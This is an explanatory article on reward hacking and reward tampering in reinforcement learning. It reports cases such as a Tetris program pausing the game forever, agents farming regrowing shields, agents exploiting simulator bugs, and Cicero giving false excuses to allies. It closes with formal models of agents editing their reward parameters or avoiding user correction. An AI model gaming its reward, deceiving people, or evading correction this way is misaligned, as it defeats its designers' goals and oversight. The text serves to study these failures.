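# Reward tampering and the easiest path: why agents exploit the environment instead of hacking their reward

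## What reward is and how it reaches an agent

Reward hacking means getting a high score on the measure a designer set without doing the job the designer had in mind. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays old Nintendo games. In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces so badly that it never completed a row. Just before the piece that would have lost the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Why did the program pause the game instead of changing its score, which was only a few bytes in the console's memory?

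The same question applies to any system that people train or program to maximise a number, including language models that write software. Answering it requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from rewards.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Tetris is a convenient example because researchers have tested learning methods on it since the 1990s, and most of them use the setup that *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) describes.

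In Tetris, the agent decides where each falling piece goes, and the environment is the game. The state is which cells of the grid are filled, plus the piece now falling. An action is one legal placement of that piece, typically out of 17, and the reward is one point for every completed row. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The standard grid allows roughly $7 \times 2^{200}$ states, too many to list an action for each. Most Tetris programs instead rate each placement with a weighted sum of a few features, such as how many holes it leaves in the stack.

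The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the agent needs no memory of how it got there. In *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, the process has five components. The agent's aim, the return $G$, is a sum of rewards:

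$$(S, A, P, R, \gamma), \qquad G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state; in Tetris, only the next shape is random. $R$ gives the reward for each such step, and $r_0, r_1, \dots$ are the rewards the agent collects. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a row completed ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a row completed now, while with $\gamma = 1$ the two are worth the same. In this framework, a good policy has a high average return.

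Nothing in that line represents what the designer hoped for. The hopes enter only through the designer's choices of states, actions and rewards, and small changes in those choices matter a good deal. With one point per row, a lost game and a paused game pay the same from then on, namely nothing, so an agent that maximises this reward has no reason to pause. But Kautenja, in *gym-tetris*, a software package that turns the Nintendo game into a training environment, also offers a reward that subtracts points whenever the stack grows taller. Under that rule a weak player loses a little with almost every piece while a paused game loses nothing, and pausing becomes the best thing a weak player can do. (If the rule also pays for completed rows, a strong player still does better by playing on.)

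The list of actions matters as much as the reward. By default, Kautenja's package gives the agent all 256 combinations of the console's eight buttons, including Start, which pauses the game. It also offers shorter lists of 20 and 6 actions. Farama, a group that maintains open-source reinforcement learning software, provides an Atari version of Tetris. Its default list has five actions (do nothing, fire, right, left and down), so an agent using that list cannot pause the game.

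### From an action to a number

The designer has a task in mind, such as playing Tetris well, but the reward that reaches the agent is a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the reward the designer intends from the reward the agent observes. The reward function is the rule, usually a computer program, that turns information about the world into the observed reward. It is part of a larger reward process, which also includes the sensors or logs that supply the information and any channel through which people update the rule. Training responds only to the observed reward, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward.

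The whole path looks like this:

action → state of the environment → sensor or log → reward function → number

In the Nintendo trainer, the agent presses a combination of buttons and the game advances one step. The software reads the score, the number of completed rows and the height of the stack. The reward function compares these readings with the previous ones, and the agent receives the difference as its reward. For a language model that writes code, the action might be an edit to a file, the state might be the contents of the project, and the log might be the test output. The reward function might be a rule that returns 1 if every test passes. In some systems, the reward function is itself a model trained on people's ratings of the agent's behaviour, so the reward also depends on those ratings.

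This path can fail at the reward function, in the environment, or through the agent's own interference. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such cases, ends by listing three unsolved problems that correspond to these failures.

A reward function can score the wrong thing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes an example from NetHack, a dungeon game with text commands. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises when they kill monsters, collect gold and go deeper. At a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in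 for the intended task, and the agents' behavior is an example of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Proxies are hard to avoid because the true goal is often achieved too rarely to learn from or is too vague to write down.

The environment can also allow something nobody foresaw. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic management system whose designers implicitly assumed that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs. An agent that finds a bug can then use it to score well. Dharna and colleagues note that designers usually fix a flawed reward by rewriting it, but close an unforeseen opening by fixing the bug or adding the missing constraint. They also call the boundary between the two problems fuzzy, since the reward and the rules of the environment specify the task together. For example, a designer could deal with the pause button either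 by removing it from the list of actions or by penalizing the agent for every second the game is paused.

Finally, the agent can change the path. The imaginary traffic system earns reward when it satisfies its users. It could do this by giving them good directions, or by nudging them to prefer destinations that are easier to reach, which changes the preferences that define success. Designers commonly assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this holds for an agent in a sealed simulator but fails for one acting in the real world, where every reward function is stored physically, on a computer or in somebody's head.

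The reward that reaches the agent does not distinguish any of these failures from success, or a hack from an inspired solution. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake but turned out to be brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues put such moves on the same spectrum as hacks and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Telling them apart requires comparing the agent's behavior with what the designer wanted, so the intended task needs its own name.

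### Learning by trial, and planning with a model

How an agent acquires its policy affects which of these failures it can find. A trial-and-error learner acts, receives the observed reward, and adjusts its policy to make rewarded actions more frequent. It can strengthen only behaviour it has already produced, even if by accident.

Evolutionary search works on whole policies. Algorta and Şimşek describe a Tetris method that drew sets of feature weights at random, played games with each, and used the best sets to decide where to draw the next batch. It completed about 350,000 rows, while weights that a self-declared average player had tuned by hand averaged 660,000. A later version with extra features averaged 35 million.

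Planning needs a model that predicts the state and reward that would follow an action, so that the agent can compare actions without taking them. Murphy's program planned using an emulator, software that imitates the console, as its model. Because the console is deterministic, the same button presses always gave the same result. The program tried some forty short sequences of presses, checked how each fared under a range of possible continuations, and kept the best. It maximised a number based on values in the game's memory, rather than the game's score as such. It chose memory locations whose values tended to rise in a short recording of Murphy playing, on the assumption that winning always means something going up.

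This partly answers the question about the pause button. The code that added up those values ran on Murphy's own computer, outside the emulated console. The program could act only by pressing buttons, and pausing took one press. Unless a bug let the game break out of the emulator, no sequence of presses in the search could change the calculation. The program could change the game's score, but only through button presses, and the ordinary way to raise it was to play Tetris well.

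A planner can take a route to reward on its first attempt if its model of the environment includes that route, whereas a trial-and-error learner has to stumble on it first. Language models are somewhere between the two. Their developers first train them on text and then use reinforcement learning to teach skills such as coding, so a model may start a task with some idea of how tests and scoring programs work.

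### Names for the failures

Researchers define reward hacking and related terms differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses "reward hacking" for any exploitation of loopholes in the process that determines the reward. It divides this into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" about as broadly, including tampering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines reward hacking more narrowly, as exploiting a loophole in the reward function, which, taken literally, excludes tampering. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments, with no separate category for tampering.

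Work on language models has added further distinctions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for exploits of flawed instructions once the model is in use. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, lists tampering as one of five forms, along with others such as flattering the user. The taxonomy in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) is inconsistent because it equates reward hacking with specification gaming but also lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. The six also include tampering and "wireheading", an older word for an agent seizing control of its own reward signal. Because definitions differ, comparing rates of reward hacking between papers requires checking what each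 paper counts.

Some definitions of reward hacking consider only the outcome, not how the agent got its reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they can rank two policies in opposite orders like this. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than some baseline policy, such as typical human driving. By that definition, a car that games its reward a little but still drives better than people is not reward hacking.

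Skalse and colleagues also find the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". If the state includes the machinery that computes the reward, a designer could in principle write a reward function that penalises every form of tampering, and any tampering that still earned a high reward would be another mistake in the reward function. That seems right in theory, but the distinction is still useful because the fixes differ. Leike and colleagues expect a more accurate reward function to cure gaming, at least in principle, whereas tampering may need stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the human feedback. The terms below follow Leike and colleagues' division.

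| Term | Meaning | Example from a Tetris trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | What the designer wants done, as opposed to what the reward measures | Playing well for a long time |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for the intended task | The count of completed rows |
| Reward process | Everything that turns events into the number the agent receives | The row counter, the scoring code, and any human ratings that adjust the code |
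| Observed reward | The number the agent actually receives | The 1 that arrives after a completed row |
| Grader | The program, model or person that scores the agent's work | The scoring code |
| Reward hacking | Getting high reward without doing the intended task, by any route | Any of the examples below except the last |
| Reward gaming | Reward hacking that leaves the reward process working as built | Dropping pieces anywhere for the few points each placement pays |
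| Environment exploit | Reward gaming through a bug, a missing rule or a permitted action | Pausing so that the stack never grows |
| Reward tampering | Interfering with the reward process itself | Either of the next two examples |
| Reward function tampering | Changing the rule that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it | Editing the scoring code to pay 100 per row |
| Reward input tampering | Feeding the reward function false information about the state of the world | Making the log show rows that nobody completed |
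| Instrumental goal | Something an agent has reason to bring about because it leads to more reward | Keeping the stack low |

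## High scores won through the environment: paused games, circling boats and simulator bugs

The paused Tetris game comes from a paper that the programmer Tom Murphy published on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference for computer scientists. The paper is full of jokes, but it includes a disclaimer that the work is "100% real", and it describes the program in enough detail to explain most of what happened.

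### How the program came to pause Tetris

*Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a talk by Murphy, describes a project with two programs. One watches a person play and deduces what winning is, and the other searches for the button presses that win the most.

Learnfun, the program that deduces what counts as winning, reads only the console's memory, 2,048 bytes that can change 60 times a second. It looks for bytes that go up, but a single byte is often not enough. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the world number and the next holds the level number. When Mario moves from level 1-4 to level 2-1, the level number drops from 4 to 1 even though he has made progress. Learnfun therefore compares memory locations in a fixed order, the way a dictionary compares letters. It checks the world number first, and the level number only if the worlds are equal.

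In general, an ordering $L$ is a list of memory locations $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_k$. To compare two snapshots of memory, $M_a$ and $M_b$, the program goes down the list to the first location $L_p$ where they differ. The snapshot with the larger value there counts as further along:

$$M_a <_L M_b \quad\text{if}\quad M_a[L_i] = M_b[L_i] \text{ for all } i < p \ \text{ and } \ M_a[L_p] < M_b[L_p]$$

Learnfun builds orderings along which a recording of human play never goes backwards. It starts with an empty list and adds memory locations at random. A location qualifies only if its value never falls, and rises at least once, between neighbouring snapshots that match on every location already in the list. The ordering is finished when no location qualifies.

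One ordering is not enough. A random one might track little more than the high byte of the score, which went up only once in the whole recording. Good measures also dip for a moment, as when Mario walks left to get round an obstacle. So learnfun builds 50 orderings from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from snapshots spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 frames apart. It weights each one by how much higher it stands at the end of the recording than at the start. (The first version got these weights wrong. Murphy had spent weeks tuning the search instead, and fixing the weights improved the play enormously.)

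The resulting measure of winning contains none of the game's rules. For Tetris, some of the orderings jumped whenever a piece landed, which suggests that they included the score. Others rose smoothly throughout the recording, apparently because they counted frames, and a frame count goes up however badly the player is doing.

Playfun, the program that presses the buttons, at first tried all 256 button combinations at every frame, and Mario just twitched in place. Murphy then cut his own recorded button presses into chunks of 10 frames, a sixth of a second each, and had playfun build its play out of those. At any moment the program holds 40 candidate futures. These are strings of chunks between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly one to thirteen seconds. It then repeats these steps:

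1. It takes the first 10 frames of each future as a possible next move.
2. It plays each move in the emulator and then, from wherever that move leads, plays out all 40 futures.
3. It scores each move by adding up the gains from the futures that make progress, and ignores the losses from the others.
4. It commits to the move with the highest total, throws out the worst futures, extends the rest and starts again.

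Ignoring the losses makes sense because the program doesn't have to follow a bad future. The trial play is slow, though. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of Mario.

Tetris opens with several menu screens, and a person has to press the Start button to get through them to the game, so some of the recorded chunks contained Start. As a result, the program spent several seconds going into the menu and back out to the title screen before it began to play.

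Once the program began playing, it placed the pieces worse than random play would, by Murphy's account. He guessed that it stacked pieces quickly instead of packing them well because each placed piece earned a few points and so looked like progress. Its play got slightly better as the screen filled up, probably because some of the futures it considered now included the end of the game. Right before the piece that would have ended the game, the program paused the game and never unpaused it.

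Murphy does not explain why pausing scored well in Tetris. In Bubble Bobble, where the program also used the pause button, he suspected that a paused game looked like modest progress because some bytes, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep advancing during a pause. The frame counters in the Tetris orderings could have had the same effect. In Bubble Bobble the program once stayed paused for about a thousand frames, discarding bad futures until it found a promising one, then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. In Tetris, with the stack at the top of the screen, it apparently never found a promising future.

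Playfun planned its moves instead of improving over many games of Tetris, and the score mattered only as far as it was among the bytes in the orderings. The story is usually told as one about learning, which is misleading. Kotaku, a video game news site, wrote that Murphy used high scores to try to teach AI programs to play, and a common version has the program "learning" to pause. Murphy kept the settings he had tuned for Super Mario Bros. and reported the first run on each new game. Playfun does learn a little, because it adjusts how often it uses each chunk as it plays, but it did not have to lose at Tetris even once to find that pausing helped.

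Murphy left the exploit in place. He mentioned a "start button problem" in his plans for future work, but was reluctant to ban the button. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, so that it could wait for better futures without pausing the game.

### A flawed score or a loose environment

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 stories of AI systems surprising their makers, most of them told first-hand by the researchers involved. They divide reward hacks into two kinds. An agent can exploit a flawed score while staying within the intended mechanics of the game, or it can exploit a loose environment, using a bug or a missing rule to get round the challenge even if the score describes the goal perfectly well. None of the agents below touched the code that computed its score, which is roughly what separates these cases from tampering.

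Stories like these show that agents do exploit their environments, but they give little evidence of how often, because people rarely report an agent that simply learned its task.

### Circling boats and regrowing shields

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with that score as its reward, which the company's researchers assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20% more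 on average than human players.

Circling the lagoon scored well because the targets reappeared. Suppose the targets on a normal run through the course are worth $F$ points in total and one circle of the lagoon is worth $p$. Circling scores more if the agent has time for more than $F/p$ circles, and the scoring doesn't limit the number of circles. OpenAI found that the agent scored higher by circling than was possible by completing the course normally.

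The post doesn't report a fix, but it suggests training on human demonstrations, adding a little human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the agent learns that the goal of a race is to finish. It warns that what the agent learns from similar games could generalise badly. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have gone in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. The same scoring rule might have worked on another course, and then nobody would have known that it was flawed.

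The shield case has better numbers behind it. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, present a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II that test how well agents cooperate. Each agent controls one soldier, and the game's own scripted AI controls the enemy. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but by default the agents also earn reward for damage along the way. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, a lighter imitation of the benchmark, set out the exact rule. At each step, the whole team receives

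$$r = 20 \times \frac{\text{damage} + 10 \times \text{kills} + 200 \ \text{(for a win)}}{\text{all enemy health and shields} + 10 \times \text{enemies} + 200}$$

where "damage" counts the health and shield points that enemies lost in that step. The scaling is meant to keep the total for a battle between 0 and 20.

The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that regrow if nobody hits them for a while, and stripping a regrown shield earns reward again. In the battle of three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight up close, each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. The denominator is therefore $5 \times 150 + 5 \times 10 + 200 = 1{,}000$, and each point of damage earns 0.02. Winning earns 4, each kill earns 0.2, and stripping one full regrown shield earns 1. A team that keeps all five Zealots alive until time runs out gives up about 5 points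 of reward for the win and the kills. It makes that back once every shield has regrown and been stripped one extra time, and any shield damage after that puts it ahead of a team that wins.

Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents repeatedly let Protoss units recover their shields and attacked them again, instead of eliminating them when they had the chance. The agents learned this by trial and error.

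Two years after the benchmark came out, *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed the same pattern in the battle of Stalkers against Zealots. Its algorithm, MA-Trace, was soon winning almost every time, but later in training the average return rose fast while the win rate dropped and became unstable. This is stronger evidence than the boat because the paper tracked the proxy (return) and the real goal (winning) separately, so the divergence is visible.

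The intended strategy may have led the agents to the exploit. Stalkers lose to Zealots at close range, so to win they have to alternate between retreating and shooting for at least 100 steps. A long retreat gives the shields time to regenerate.

It is unclear what the designers did about the exploit. Dharna and colleagues write that somebody patched it but do not say how. The patch cannot have fixed the problem for everyone, given the 2021 result, and Michalski and colleagues warned in 2023 that regeneration can push returns above 20. The benchmark also offers a simpler reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives agents nothing for a regrown shield. But Samvelyan and colleagues encourage everyone to use the default reward so that comparisons are fair. They judge the finished agents by win rate, which farming shields does not raise.

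### Borrowed armies, surfed boxes and an accidental radio

Rewarding only victory can also go wrong. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, recalled early experiments that gave no extra reward for damage and presumably rewarded only winning. The rewards went up, and the team thought training was going as planned. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over the soldiers and fought the battle.

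The reward was hard to fault, since the goal was to win and the agents' side was winning. The agents ran out of bounds because this is much easier to learn than controlling a soldier precisely in coordination with several others. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers changed the logic at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in.

The benchmark also removes a similar source of unearned reward. In StarCraft II, an idle soldier under attack automatically fights back, so an agent could earn some reward for damage by standing still. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the agents' soldiers by making copies of them with two settings changed, and left the enemy's soldiers as they were. They say this is meant to make agents discover tactics for themselves, and do not connect it with the escapes.

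Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found several openings of this kind in hide-and-seek. They trained two teams in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, which is the object of the game. In the first versions, the playground had no edge. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall, then ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then walled in the playground and penalized agents for straying outside it.

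With the playground closed, the teams developed the strategies that the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers then brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and surfed it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along whether or not it was on the ground. The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues describe no fix for either bug.

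The radio is a stranger case because the experiment had no software environment that could contain bugs. In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. An evolutionary search set the switches on a board of real transistors, tested each circuit and built new ones from the best. The researchers deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the timing, to force the search towards something unusual. Circuits scored points for producing any measurable signal, for getting close to 25,000 cycles per second and for holding the frequency steady. The reward for any signal, even noise, gave the search something to start from.

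One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly, so it was not really oscillating. The search had produced a radio receiver that used metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The circuit passed because the test sampled each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the stray signals were stable enough over that time. Dharna and colleagues mention no repair here either.

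### How the repair decides the category

A designer could stop most of these cases, like the pause, by changing either the score or the environment, so they don't divide neatly into flawed scores and loose environments. The middle columns of this table give one possible fix of each kind, though some of these fixes are illustrations that nobody has tried.

| Case | Change to the score | Change to the environment | What the researchers did |
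|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing Tetris | Subtract points for paused time | Remove the Start button | Left it; Murphy suggested letting the program skip a turn |
| Circling in CoastRunners | Pay for progress along the course | Stop the targets from reappearing | Reported no repair |
| Farming shields | Pay only for winning | Stop the shields from regrowing | Made a patch, details unknown |
| Leaving the control zone | Penalise agents when the built-in AI takes over | Keep the built-in AI from taking over | Changed the environment |
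| Running away in hide-and-seek | Penalise distance from the playground | Put walls around the playground | Did both |
| Evolving a radio | Sample the signal for longer | Screen the circuit from radio waves | Reported no repair |

Dharna and colleagues file the StarCraft escapes under loose environments because the designers changed the boundary. They write that the same behaviour would count as hacking the reward function if the designers had instead penalised the agents for letting the built-in AI take over. The hiders who ran away could also have gone under flawed scores, but Dharna and colleagues put them with the environment cases because the researchers changed both the reward and the playground.

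So a case's category depends at least as much on what somebody did about the problem as on what caused it. The radio, for example, is grouped with the environment cases because the signal came from the surrounding laboratory, but Bird and Layzell start their explanation with the score, which rewarded circuits for amplifying anything, including noise.

Designers can sometimes also intervene by changing what the agent observes, which does not fit neatly under either the score or the environment. Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before, hoping that it would explore. It left the starting room but stopped in the first town, at a spot where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept changing the picture enough to count as new. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty, which is a change to the score. Freezing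 the animations would have been a change to the environment. But Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap also depended on the agent receiving raw pixels. An agent that received only the information that flowers were nearby would not have got stuck there, though they suspect it might have found some other endless source of novelty.

The division is still useful because it gives a designer two different places to look, and in practice a fix in one place does not replace a fix in the other. Rewarding StarCraft agents only for victory removes the reward for regrowing shields, but it does not stop agents from winning by running out of bounds.

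### When a surprise is welcome

AlphaGo's move 37 surprised people about as much as any of these exploits. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, though Go players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, said they spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would unfold. AlphaGo won, and Go players went on to study the move.

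The obvious reason nobody calls this reward hacking is that AlphaGo's goal of winning at Go was exactly what its designers wanted, so any legal way to win was a good one. The poker program Libratus is similar. In 2017 it sometimes bet around $10,000 on a pot of about $100, a habit that professionals associated with bad players. Libratus beat the professionals, and overbetting became much more popular in high-stakes games.

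But agents can exploit the environment even when the reward matches the stated goal. The StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds were on the winning side too, and the seekers on their boxes really did find the hiders. The StarCraft benchmark was meant for studying how agents cooperate, so the agents were supposed to do the fighting themselves, but the reward for winning didn't require that.

Another test is whether the solution still works outside the set-up that produced it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball, and it could even put out fireballs that had begun to form. They pointed out that such a policy would fail in the actual game. The evolved radio would presumably have lost its signal if someone had switched off the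 nearby computers. Move 37, by contrast, is as good on any other Go board. This test identifies many exploits, but not the one in CoastRunners, because the boat scored its points in the real game.

Whether exploiting a bug is a problem or an achievement depends on what people wanted the result for. In Super Mario Bros., Murphy's program got Mario onto an otherwise unreachable platform by bouncing him off an enemy above him. The game has a bug that counts contact with an enemy as a stomp whenever Mario is moving downward, even if the enemy is on top. Surfing on boxes likewise relies on a bug in a physics simulator. Baker and colleagues considered it an unintended exploit because they wanted strategies like those a person might try. Murphy was delighted by his program's trick, and he lists bug exploitation among its achievements.

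People who collect these cases have to make the same judgement. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the introduction to a long list of them, describes the category as somewhat vague and limits it to behaviours that are clearly hacks, rather than solutions that are just not very good.

It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has exploited a loophole. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an agent for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Its designers matched its messages to its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, noticed that when Cicero was about to do something an ally would dislike, it often stopped writing to that ally. It had drafted honest messages, but a filter had rejected all of them as bad strategy. On the next turn Cicero would quite often apologise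 and say that it had not seen the ally's message in time, and the ally would often forgive it. This was a good tactic if the goal was a strong Diplomacy player, but a loophole if the goal was an honest one, because the constraint covered Cicero's plans but not its excuses.

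## What counts as tampering with the reward

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues published a formal account of reward tampering, covering tampering with the reward function and with its input, and they revised it in 2021. Their definitions are precise enough to apply to particular cases, although some cases are hard to classify.

### One state, two rewards

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one fixed rule turns the state into a reward. Everitt and colleagues let the rule change over time. They write it as $R(S;\Theta)$, where $S$ is the state and $\Theta$ stands for adjustable parameters, such as how many points a diamond is worth. The agent observes one reward and the designer intends another:

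$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \ \text{ (observed)} \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*) \ \text{ (intended)}$$

$\Theta_t$ is the setting in use at time $t$, and $\Theta_*$ is the setting that would reward the intended task.

The probability distribution $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$ describes how the setting in use can change from one step to the next. It depends on $\Theta_*$ because a user who corrects the rule moves it towards what they want. It depends on the agent's action $A_t$ because the agent may be able to seek out a correction, avoid one, or edit the rule itself.

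An agent can influence its reward function without tampering with it. For example, an agent that goes to its user and receives a correction has influenced its reward function, and the designer is probably glad that it did. The designer usually assumes that the reward function in use will end up matching the intended one as long as certain conditions hold, typically that the agent doesn't edit the source code or interfere with the feedback. Everitt and colleagues represent these conditions as a set of allowed combinations of state and action. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by violating one of the conditions.

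### The path test

Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram to work out what an agent has reason to influence. The diagram represents a decision problem as nodes connected by arrows, with no loops. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for its rewards, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

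In an ordinary Markov decision process, the arrows run from an action to the next state and from that state to its reward. Once the reward function can change, it needs nodes of its own, and the agent's first action can then affect the next reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

Users care about the state of the world, $S_2$, and rarely about the contents of the scoring code. They therefore want the agent to earn its reward through $S_2$, rather than get more reward by changing the scoring rule, $\Theta_2$.

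An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. So an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing forwards, from one of its actions to one of its rewards. Otherwise, either the agent's actions can't affect the thing or the thing can't affect the agent's reward.

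*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks on them. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The user's opinions after reading the posts are therefore on a path from action to reward, but their original opinions are not, because the system cannot change them. So the system may have reason to shift opinions, for example by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably.

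*Agent Incentives* also gives a formal definition of the incentive in question. Suppose that an agent makes one decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. It has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

$U$ is the total reward and $o$ is what the agent knows when it decides. $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have if the agent made some decision $d$. $U_{X_d}$ is the total reward the agent would get if $X$ took that value while everything else stayed as it was under the optimal policy. If replacing $X$ with $X_d$ changes the expected reward, part of the reward comes from the agent's control of $X$.

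The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if $X$ lies on a directed path from the decision to a reward. The "only if" direction follows from the reasoning above, since without a path the two sides of the formula are equal. For the "if" direction, the paper shows that in any diagram with such a path, the numbers can be chosen so that the incentive exists, so no test that uses only the arrows could do better.

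However, Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. An arrow means only that one node can depend on another, and in a particular case the effect may be zero. The diagram also can't compare the strengths of two incentives, so it won't predict which of two open routes an agent will take. And it has to include the right arrows, but the designers of the hide-and-seek playground probably wouldn't have drawn one from standing on a box to sliding across the floor.

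The test also doesn't show what an agent is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intentions, which concern its reasons for choosing its policy, from its incentives, which concern whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling the variable. Although the same path criterion applies to both, an agent could have an incentive to tamper without discovering that it can.

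The diagrams also show when an agent's only reason to influence something, such as a sensor, is to make it more informative. This is the case when every path from that thing to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions. For example, a robot that switches on a light to find a box gains from the light only because it can then choose its next actions better.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. To make tampering possible, the grid has two tiles that store what each kind of object is worth, and the agent can walk on them. The observed reward at each step is

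$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and stepping on its tile flips it. When the agent visits the user's tile, both parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. They start the wrong way round, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. The designer's conditions are that the agent doesn't avoid the user, who stands next to the agent's starting position, and doesn't step on the parameter tiles.

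The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, so it is easy to calculate how much reward different plans earn per step once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Value of a diamond, a rock | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, push the diamond | +1, −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walk around the user, push the rocks | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
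| Set both parameters to +1, push everything | +1, +1 | The diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |

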